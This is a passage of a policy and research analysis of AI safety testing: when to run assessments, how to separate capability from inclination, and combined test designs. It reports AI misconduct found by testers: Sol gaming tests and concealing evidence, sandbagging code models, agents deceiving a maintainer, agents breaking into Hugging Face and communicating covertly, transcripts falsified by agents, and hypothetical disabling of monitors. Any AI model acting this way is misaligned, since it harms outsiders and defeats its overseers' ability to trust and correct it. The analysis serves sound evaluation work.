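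At a minimum, the code requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the EU market. The company must update its report on the model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the company is planning the change itself, it must update the report before making the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed or when a more capable one will follow within a month. Companies review their overall safety frameworks at least once a year.

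### Testing before internal use

A full assessment tied to public release can come months after a model starts doing real work. According to SC Media, Anthropic was using its most capable unreleased model heavily in August 2026 to write software and automate engineering. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so a test timed to public release would have come too late.

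Internal use can also affect later tests. According to Anthropic's policy, a model in wide use at an AI company may have opportunities to manipulate how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence used to judge their safety. A company that waits until release to test whether a model tends to do this could be relying on software or analysis that the model has already altered. So the company needs to run alignment tests before it gives a model access to its training and evaluation systems, even if no customer will ever use the model.

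Some policies now cover internal use, but the company mostly decides which cases qualify. OpenAI's framework applies to significant internal agents if they represent a substantial advance in capability. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model and has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

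Critics doubt that these rules are strict enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that a separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI's later requirement for a review before employees use a model is a clear improvement on both counts if outsiders can see what the reviews involve. Outsiders are beginning to get this information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give outside assessors access to checkpoints and training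 data, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run.

The test also needs precautions, because an evaluation of hacking ability gives the model tools and a reason to use them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. A company can run these containment checks before the full assessment, when it knows least about the new model.

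### A nine-month training run

An invented example shows how the triggers work together. A company starts a nine-month training run with a model that has a 12-hour time horizon. The horizon doubles every four months, and the company regards 40 hours as dangerous, so the model will cross the threshold around the end of month 7. As before, a full assessment costs $500,000. It takes a month, and installing safeguards takes another month. To have the safeguards ready in time, the company must start the assessment by the end of month 5.

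The company also runs a $5,000 proxy test every week to predict the horizon. The formula gives a margin of about 1.5 for a week between proxy tests and two months to assess and respond, so the company sets the indicative threshold at 27 hours. The model reaches this after about 4.7 months, the next proxy test detects it within a week, and the safeguards are ready just before the end of month 7.

As a backstop, the company runs a full assessment whenever six months have passed since the last one. It responds to any full assessment that finds a horizon of 27 hours or more, and it always runs one when training ends. The table compares this mixed schedule with its two parts used separately:

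| What happens | Proxy flags only | Six-month interval only | Mixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, accurate proxy | In time | 1 month late | In time |
| Steady growth, proxy never flags | 4 months late | 1 month late | 1 month late |
| Ability suddenly doubles at the end of month 4 | About 2 months late | 4 months late | About 2 months late |
| Growth half as fast, threshold not reached | No extra assessment | One unnecessary assessment | One unnecessary assessment |

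When growth is steady and the proxy works, the mixed schedule costs $195,000 for 39 proxy tests and $500,000 for one full assessment, plus the cost of the full assessment at the end. Starting a full assessment every month from month 1 to month 8 would cost $4 million and keep a testing team permanently busy.

In the second row, the proxy never flags the model, perhaps because the model is sandbagging or the proxy has stopped tracking real ability. The backstop reduces the delay from four months to one, provided the full assessment doesn't share the proxy's fault. To remove the delay, the company could run the backstop every three months and lower the level at which it acts to 17 hours. The first assessment would then find a horizon of 20 hours, and safeguards would be ready two months early. The right interval therefore depends on how much the company trusts its proxy. Three months is safer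 for a new proxy, and six may be enough for one that has agreed with several full assessments.

None of the schedules deals well with the model's sudden doubling from 24 hours to 48. The proxy flags it within a week, but testing and safeguards take two more months. The company can limit the damage only by restricting the model as soon as the proxy flags it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly required prompt action to reduce the risk if the full safeguards weren't ready. If the jump comes from a planned change, such as a new set of tools, the company can also test a copy of the model with those tools before deploying them.

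The example leaves out false alarms, which add up quickly in weekly testing. With the 20% false alarm rate of the invented proxy described earlier, 20 weekly tests of a model below the indicative threshold would produce four false flags on average. Following up each one with a full assessment would cost $2 million. If the errors were independent, requiring two flags in a row would reduce the average to less than one and add a week's delay. But weekly checkpoints are similar and take the same test, so a proxy that wrongly flags one may well flag the next ten.

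### Fixed dates or judgement

Testing at fixed intervals can waste money on models that have hardly changed, but a six-month rule limits this waste to two assessments a year, however many updates a company makes. At $500,000 each, two assessments cost $1 million, while assessing each of 20 small updates would cost $10 million. Waste is therefore a much stronger objection to a full assessment for every release than to a calendar backstop. An unnecessary assessment also costs far less than a missed crossing. If a miss costs $71.5 million, the break-even figure from the earlier example, an extra assessment pays for itself when it has at least a 0.7% chance of preventing one.

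The more serious loss may be staff time. If experts spend a month testing a nearly unchanged model, they aren't building the harder tests that Bova and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's experience also shows that a deadline can lead to a rushed test. A rushed test may be worse than a late one if people treat a poor result as reassurance.

Discretion avoids both problems, but the people who decide whether to test usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without its participation. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a barrier to effective testing and suggest that it is common under tight deadlines. A company reasoning this way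 dismisses a warning as a false alarm, then puts its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

Discretion doesn't always lead to less testing. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 although its published framework set no date or compute limit for a pause. But the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an ambiguous proxy score a week before a launch.

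A fixed interval with narrow exceptions is probably the better arrangement. A company could skip an assessment if the new version scored no higher on the proxy, with the same scaffold and tools, than a version it had already assessed in full, and if it published its reasons. The EU code's six-month rule already has exceptions of this kind. Outside reviewers could check the reasons, and such reviewers are more credible if the company doesn't choose them alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers for its Risk Reports.

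When Anthropic lengthened its fixed testing interval from three months to six, outsiders could see the change and work out its effect on the safety margin. They also know about the three-day delay, because the policy set a date and Anthropic reported missing it. If a policy requires a test only when the company sees a plausible chance of danger, outsiders have no set date from which to count a delay.

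## Why one score can mix ability and inclination

The same test result can have two opposite explanations. If an agent does nothing harmful in 100 runs, it may have been able to cause harm and never tried, or it may have tried often and failed every time. In the first case, the agent would become dangerous if its tendencies changed, and in the second, if someone gave it better tools.

### Three probabilities behind one result

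The chance that a run ends in harm is

P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

An agent can leak a password, for instance, only if it comes across one, tries to send it out and gets past the network's controls. The opportunity depends mostly on the situation, the attempt on the model's inclination, and the success on its ability. Alignment evaluations try to estimate how likely the model is to make an attempt. Capability evaluations tell the model to make the attempt, then estimate its chance of success. This approach fits a philosophical definition cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

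In an invented example, two models have an opportunity to cause harm in each of 100 runs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per opportunity | 0.5% | 50% |
| Successes per attempt | 90% | 1% |
| Harm per opportunity | 0.45% | 0.5% |
| Chance of no harm in 100 runs | 64% | 61% |
| Harm per opportunity if better tools raise success to 90% | 0.45% | 45% |

Both models will probably pass, but better tools would make model B about 90 times as harmful. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without harm show only that harm occurs in less than about 3% of opportunities. If the tester knows that a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the tester can infer that it attempts harm in less than about 3.3% of opportunities. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the same result is consistent with the model attempting harm at every opportunity.

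Counting attempts as well as harm would separate these two models, since B would make about 50 attempts and A would probably make none. This is harder when a model is too weak to make a recognisable attempt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied this problem in agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments from real sessions at which the next action could be safe or unsafe, such as a screen that demands payment before the user can download a song. The agent could take the safe action (asking the user), take the unsafe one (paying) or do neither, perhaps by tapping the wrong part of the screen. These are the results for four of the eight agents, on the 684 cases that software could score:

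| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Unsafe share when it did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 69% |

AutoGLM avoided harm 90.5% of the time, the second-best result of the eight and slightly better than Gemini's, but mostly by doing nothing relevant. When it did act, it chose the unsafe action more than twice as often as Gemini did. Several agents also looked safer when Tang and colleagues withheld the screenshots on 200 of the cases, with the average rate of unsafe actions falling from 13.0% to 4.1%.

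Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with how often they did something relevant, but only at 0.24 with how often they chose safely when they did. With so few agents, the true second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this doesn't show that ability and safe choices are unrelated. The "neither" column is also an imperfect measure of inability. Changing the agents' instructions to require less confirmation from the user raised Gemini's figure from 30.0% to 46.5% on a subset of cases, although the model was the same.

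### Three time horizons for one model

Capability tests have the same problem when a model can pass without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

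The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Doing the task within the rules |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the runs without cheating |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Getting a pass by any means |

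The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, this gap represents more than 18 months of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the choice of rule also changes how the models rank.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It cheats in 60 of them and gets a pass each time. It makes the other 40 attempts honestly and succeeds in 20. The tester wants to know how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure gives a score of 20%, which is correct if the model cheats only when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success gives 80%, which is correct if the model cheats on tasks it could have done, because cheating is quicker. Dropping the runs with cheating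 gives 50%, which is about right if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have done the task. The tester can't tell from the scores which of these assumptions is true.

METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but any cheating that reviewers missed would make that figure too high as an estimate of honest work. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far longer than the suite can measure reliably. It also treats finding a bug in the scoring as equivalent to days of engineering, though the two may require quite different skills.

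The scoring rules suit different decisions. A company that wants to leave Sol unsupervised on a software project should use the lowest estimate, because a faked result is useless to it. A developer checking a capability threshold can't safely use that estimate, because the model may be able to do much more than it did without cheating. To judge the threshold, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own scores and partly on a trend that an individual model could depart from.

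METR also believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the test.

### Unable or unwilling

OpenAI distinguished inability from misalignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its paper on the Codex models. Informally, a system is misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A system that lacks the ability is only incompetent. For experiments, the paper gives a stricter version, in which a model is misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another and it meets two conditions:

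- It is able to produce the preferred output, perhaps after better prompting or a little fine-tuning.
- It is able to tell when the user wants that output and when the user wants the other one.

To test whether Codex models sometimes write worse code than they can, OpenAI showed them three solved programming problems before asking them to solve a new one. The example solutions were correct in some prompts and had subtle bugs in others, such as a count that was off by one. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although their results after the correct ones showed that they could do better. Telling the models to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between their results after correct and buggy examples was wider in larger models.

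This is good evidence that the models were not doing their best for the user, but the buggy examples might have confused them, which would make the result a failure of ability. OpenAI thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of poor code. The argument also relies on OpenAI's untested assumption that the models could easily learn to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

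By this definition, Sol's cheating would count as misalignment even on tasks it couldn't have solved, because it could have stopped and reported failure. The tester would still have to show that Sol could tell the shortcut was against the rules. But the tester wouldn't need to know whether Sol's true time horizon was 11 hours or 270, so testers can sometimes establish a model's inclination without determining its ability.

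*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) later applied the same distinction to agents that operate computers. Its method is to read the agent's written reasoning and check whether the agent intended the harmful action or made a mistake, such as misreading the screen, while pursuing a harmless goal. The aim is to find problems that greater ability alone won't fix. The method works only as far as the written reasoning reveals why the agent acted.

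### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can have "safety" in its name and still mostly measure ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this by combining 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer:

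| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
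| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They regard WMDP as less open to this because its score falls as models become more capable. But the correlation between WMDP scores and capability is −0.88, which is as much of a problem for measuring inclination as a correlation of 0.88 would be. WMDP measures what a model knows, which is weak evidence of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

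Calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a formula can mix the two. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model is right in a share q of its answers and always states a confidence of c, its Brier score is

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but states only 75% confidence gets a better (lower) score of about 0.11, even though its stated confidence is too low. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the calibration term.

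For other benchmarks, removing a term from the formula can't separate ability from inclination. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an unfinished post from early 2024, gives truthfulness as an example. Honesty means saying what one believes, and truthfulness also requires those beliefs to be correct. If a model always says what it believes, and the share of its beliefs that are correct rises from 60% to 90%, its truthfulness score rises by 30 points without any change in its honesty.

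The correlations don't prove that a benchmark measures nothing but ability. Companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured inclination perfectly. The data are also from 2024, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern. But the correlations do show that a rising score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA isn't enough to conclude that a model's inclinations have improved. This matters most to funders and researchers deciding what to work on, because they have less reason to prioritise a problem that shrinks as models get larger.

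### Arguments for measuring separately

The strongest practical reason is that measuring ability and measuring inclination require different conditions. Pushing a model to its limit doesn't show what the released version tends to do in ordinary use. A tester also can't learn much about ability from the released version if it refuses half the questions.

But *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out that worst-case testing may be more appropriate than gentle testing when a tendency could have severe consequences, and suggests measuring how much prompting it takes to bring the behaviour out. The argument therefore supports running a model under several conditions and reporting each result separately, but it doesn't require two unrelated sets of tasks.

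A second argument is that outside groups may do more for safety by testing tendencies than by testing capabilities. Accurate capability tests help developers improve their models, and so do the scaffolds that testers build to get the best performance. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build such tests, so an outside group that builds another may add little to safety while speeding up progress it would prefer to slow down. Companies have less reason to measure a tendency such as flattery, which may keep users coming back. A public ranking of models by flattery would give them a reason to reduce it.

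This is a good reason for outside groups with limited money to favour alignment tests, but there are exceptions on both sides. A test of whether a model can help make a virus has much less commercial value than a coding benchmark. Cheating on coding tasks annoys customers, so companies already want to measure and reduce it. A public ranking helps only if its score measures the tendency. If the score rises with capability, as with TruthfulQA in 2024, the ranking rewards companies for building stronger models. Developers can also restrict what outsiders publish about behaviour, as they can with ability. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

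Ability and inclination also affect success differently. More ability shouldn't make a model less likely to succeed, but it can have too much or too little of a tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, and a model will miss it if it is either too cautious or too reckless. They give the chance of a correct answer as

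P = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the ends of the acceptable range, a sets how quickly success falls outside it, and A makes the highest possible value 1. If there is no upper limit, this becomes the item response formula for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then predicted which questions twelve models would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks. One set of predictions used ratings of the abilities that each question required, and another added ratings of tendencies, such as caution about answering without enough knowledge. When the benchmark was new to the predictor, the added ratings made it 1.9 percentage points more likely to rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.15 points and could easily be chance. Measuring abilities and tendencies separately therefore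 seems to help slightly when predicting behaviour in a new setting. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long agent tasks, which they did not test.

### Arguments for measuring together

The main difficulty with separate tests is that inclination can change with ability. In 2021, larger Codex models fell further short of the best work they could do. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic. Developers therefore can't assume that an alignment result still applies to a stronger model, even one trained in the same way. They need to repeat alignment tests after large gains in ability, as well as after changes to the training that shapes behaviour.

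Multiplying results from separate tests can also give the wrong answer. Suppose there are 100 tasks in which a model could exploit a bug in the scoring. When a tester tells it to try on all of them, it succeeds on 50. Under normal conditions, it tries on only 20. Multiplying 50% by 20% predicts 10 successful exploits, but if the model tries only where it can succeed, all 20 attempts will succeed. The formula at the start of this section still holds, but its last term is the success rate on tasks the model chooses to attempt, while a capability test measures the success rate on tasks the tester chooses.

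Some dangers also arise only when abilities combine. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that can both recognise tests and deceive people, though each ability might look manageable alone.

A model's ability also affects how much of its inclinations testers can see. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says a test before release can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Catching obvious misbehaviour is also weak evidence that the same monitoring would catch a careful model.

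A simpler argument for a combined measure is that users and victims experience only the result. Someone whose phone agent buys an unwanted subscription has lost the money, whether the agent misjudged what it was allowed to do or tapped the wrong button. For common harms, the combined rate under realistic conditions is the right basis for deciding whether to release a model. The developer can also check the rate after release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. But the rate applies only while the model, its tools and its users stay roughly the same. Model B's harm rate of 0.5% might be acceptable for a minor harm, but the company would need to know about the 50% attempt rate before giving the model better tools.

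### Which term to measure first

The chance of harm is never larger than any of the three probabilities, so a developer who can't measure all three can still set an upper limit on it by measuring one. If a model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts even with the best elicitation, it causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 opportunities, however often it tries. METR tested Sol's capability instead of its alignment for a similar reason. It thinks limited capability does more than alignment to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models low.

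This reasoning works best for harms that are difficult to cause and that a system has few opportunities to cause, since even a low rate can cause many harms over millions of uses. It also depends on an accurate capability test, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests can't generally rule out a harmful capability or behaviour.

The limit also becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model succeeds in half its attempts to cause harm, a developer who wants harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 opportunities has to show that the model tries in fewer than 1 in 500. That takes about 1,500 runs in which the model has a real opportunity to cause harm and never tries, and these runs provide little evidence if the model can recognise them as tests.

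## Designs that assess capability and alignment together

A developer can measure both how often a model attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds without building two sets of tests. It can run the same tasks under two different instructions, or search the transcripts of capability tests for misconduct. It can also screen every model with a cheap test and run the expensive tests only on those that look worrying.

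### One set of tasks, two instructions

In an invented example, a developer builds 100 office tasks in which an agent could disable the software that monitors it. When the developer tells the agent to disable the monitor, it succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. When the developer gives it only the office work, it tries to disable the monitor in 3 of 100 runs. Multiplying 60% by 3% gives an estimated rate of successful sabotage of 1.8%.

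A successor model succeeds in 90 of 100 runs when told to and still makes 3 unprompted attempts in 100, so its estimated rate is 2.7%. The risk has risen by half, although the model seems no more inclined to interfere. A developer who repeated only the unprompted runs would have seen three attempts both times and reported no change. At this attempt rate, further gains in ability could raise the estimate to at most 3%. The developer can now reduce the risk most by reducing the attempts.

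The design saves the cost of building a second set of tasks and a second scoring method. A developer that has already run the tasks as a capability test pays only for the unprompted runs.

But 100 runs per instruction is too few to measure the attempt rate precisely. With three attempts in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the figure estimated at 1.8% could be about 0.4% to 5%. The rise in success from 60 to 90 is much too large to be chance, but two results of 3 in 100 are compatible with the successor's true attempt rate being a fifth of its predecessor's or nearly five times as high.

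Dividing the runs unequally helps. If s is the success rate in n instructed runs and a is the attempt rate in m unprompted runs, the square of the estimate's relative error is roughly

(1 − s)/(sn) + (1 − a)/(am)

In the example, the first term is 0.007 and the second is 0.32, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unprompted runs. For a total of 200 runs, the best split is about 25 instructed and 175 unprompted, which lowers the relative error from 57% to 46%. Reducing it to 20% would take more than 1,000 runs.

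Multiplying the rates is also accurate only if unprompted attempts succeed as often as instructed ones. If the agent attempts sabotage only on tasks where it always succeeds, the true rate is 3% instead of 1.8%. Because both sets of runs use the same tasks, the developer can correct for this by running each task several times under each instruction, multiplying the two rates for each task and averaging the products across tasks. The developer couldn't make this correction if separate capability and alignment tests used different tasks.

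Within a task, unprompted sabotage attempts can still differ from prompted ones. An agent that decides on sabotage halfway through its work may have few tokens left, or may try to hide what it is doing, which is harder than sabotaging openly. It may also wait for a moment when it is likely to succeed. The developer can check whether the unprompted attempts worked, but three attempts are too few to test the assumption. If the true success rate were 60%, all three would still succeed about 22% of the time.

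A model may also refuse the harmful instruction. The developer then has to measure ability on a version with less safety training and inclination on the version it plans to release. Anthropic measured ability this way for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its safety tests, describes a simulation in which a version with reduced safety training planned and ran a covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 but not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. To measure inclination too, Anthropic would need to give the released model ordinary publicity work in the same simulation and count how often it used covert methods without being asked.

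### Reading capability tests for misconduct

Capability tests produce long records of agents' actions, which a developer can search for misconduct without paying for new runs. Two investigations in the summer of 2026 found much more than the testers had been looking for.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

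| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The intervals were calculated as if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol may therefore be partly due to one unusual run that influenced others.

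The two ranges were tests of hacking skill, and nobody had planned to measure whether agents would deceive strangers. This gives the evidence one advantage over a purpose-built alignment test, in which a model may notice that the temptation was staged. However, AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence on this as mixed so far.

The rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, although AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. A tester could add a third instruction to the two-instruction design, one that forbids the act, to see how much of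 the misconduct an explicit rule would prevent.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also began during a capability test, in which agents had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a Redwood researcher found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

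Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were trying to fool the scoring software, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, so simple incompetence is an unlikely explanation. Counting solved tasks would not have revealed this behaviour.

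### What transcript review costs

Having experts read a small sample of transcripts is cheap but unreliable. If AISI had picked 10 of the 122 transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of the 10 bad runs would have been 59%. For a behaviour that occurred in only one run, the chance of including that run would have been 8%. AISI both scanned all the transcripts automatically and had experts examine them. It is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which requires no new runs.

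Review can still cost more than the tests. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and the messages, and to run experiments. That is up to about $300 per transcript, and ten times what HAL spent to run 21,730 rollouts. Even so, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

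The transcripts were also unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Testers therefore need another record that the agents can't alter. AISI got its first warning from such a record, when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic.

Access to transcripts from inside a company depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

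### When a realistic test does harm

AISI had given its agents internet access because human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. Removing it could have made a model look less capable than it is. The harm went through this connection, and the agents did not try to break out of AISI's sandbox, the sealed environment that protects its other systems. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

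Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed similar incidents on 4 August, the same day as AISI. So the problem wasn't confined to one badly configured evaluation, and the budget for any realistic test of hacking ability should now include containment.

AISI is adding finer controls on network access and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Monitoring adds a modest amount to the computing bill. OpenAI's figure for the cost of monitoring is 20% of the cost of the activity being monitored. At that rate, monitoring would add $710 to the $3,550 cost of running AISI's earlier set of cyber tasks with five attempts at each. Building the controls and responding to alerts takes staff time, which probably costs more. AISI also lost testing time after an incident, because it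 stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models.

Containment can make a test less realistic, but testers can restore some realism by giving agents a local copy of the tools they would normally download. That copy also needs monitoring, because the agents in the OpenAI incident communicated through an internal service intended only for installing software.

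A cheaper precaution is to check that every task has a legitimate solution. Impossible tasks contributed to both incidents, and AISI now plans to check for them. A developer may still want to include some, because they show what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. It should run them in a test environment where the agent can't reach anyone outside.

### Testing in tiers

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Joaquin Vanschoren (2025) suggests two tiers of tests to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to public health, security or society. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models that pose such risk. The two-tier design is meant to limit the number of models that need expensive safety tests. Vanschoren wrote as an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre, the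 European Commission's science service, and his views are not the Commission's.

Every general-purpose model would take the tier 1 tests, which include inexpensive capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using conversations with simulated users. A model that scored below a minimum capability level and showed no warning signs would generally need no further testing.

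Tier 2 consists of more rigorous tests for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking and manipulation. It would apply to models above the capability threshold and to any model intended for a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, even if it falls below that threshold. A group of experts would set the threshold and decide what counts as a red flag. Vanschoren gives no figures for the threshold, the red flags or the cost of the tests.

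As a hypothetical example, if tier 1 costs $5,000 per model and tier 2, the full safety tests, costs $100,000, then giving 200 models the full tests would cost $20 million. If tier 1 exempts 150 of them, the total falls to $6 million, with $1 million for running tier 1 on all 200 models and $5 million for running tier 2 on the other 50. This saves 70%.

The proposal conflicts with one of Vanschoren's own arguments. He warns that a model with mediocre general scores could still help with nuclear attacks or cyberattacks, and he values safety benchmarks because they can identify such models. But his scheme usually exempts models with mediocre scores from those benchmarks. The red flags in tier 1 don't close this gap, because they cover manipulation and loss of control but not weapons or hacking. A model trained heavily on biology could score poorly on general benchmarks, raise no flag and be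 exempt, unless its developer had designed it for a sensitive field.

The description of tier 2 is also incomplete. A weak model that raises a red flag loses its exemption, but Vanschoren doesn't list red flags among the reasons for entering tier 2. He presumably means such a model to enter that tier.

Low ability limits the harm a model can cause, but a general score is only a proxy for the specific ability that matters. The limit is also weaker for manipulation, because a mediocre model with millions of users can cause a lot of harm in total. Vanschoren's study is one part of a three-part recommendation, and another part covers how many people a model reaches.

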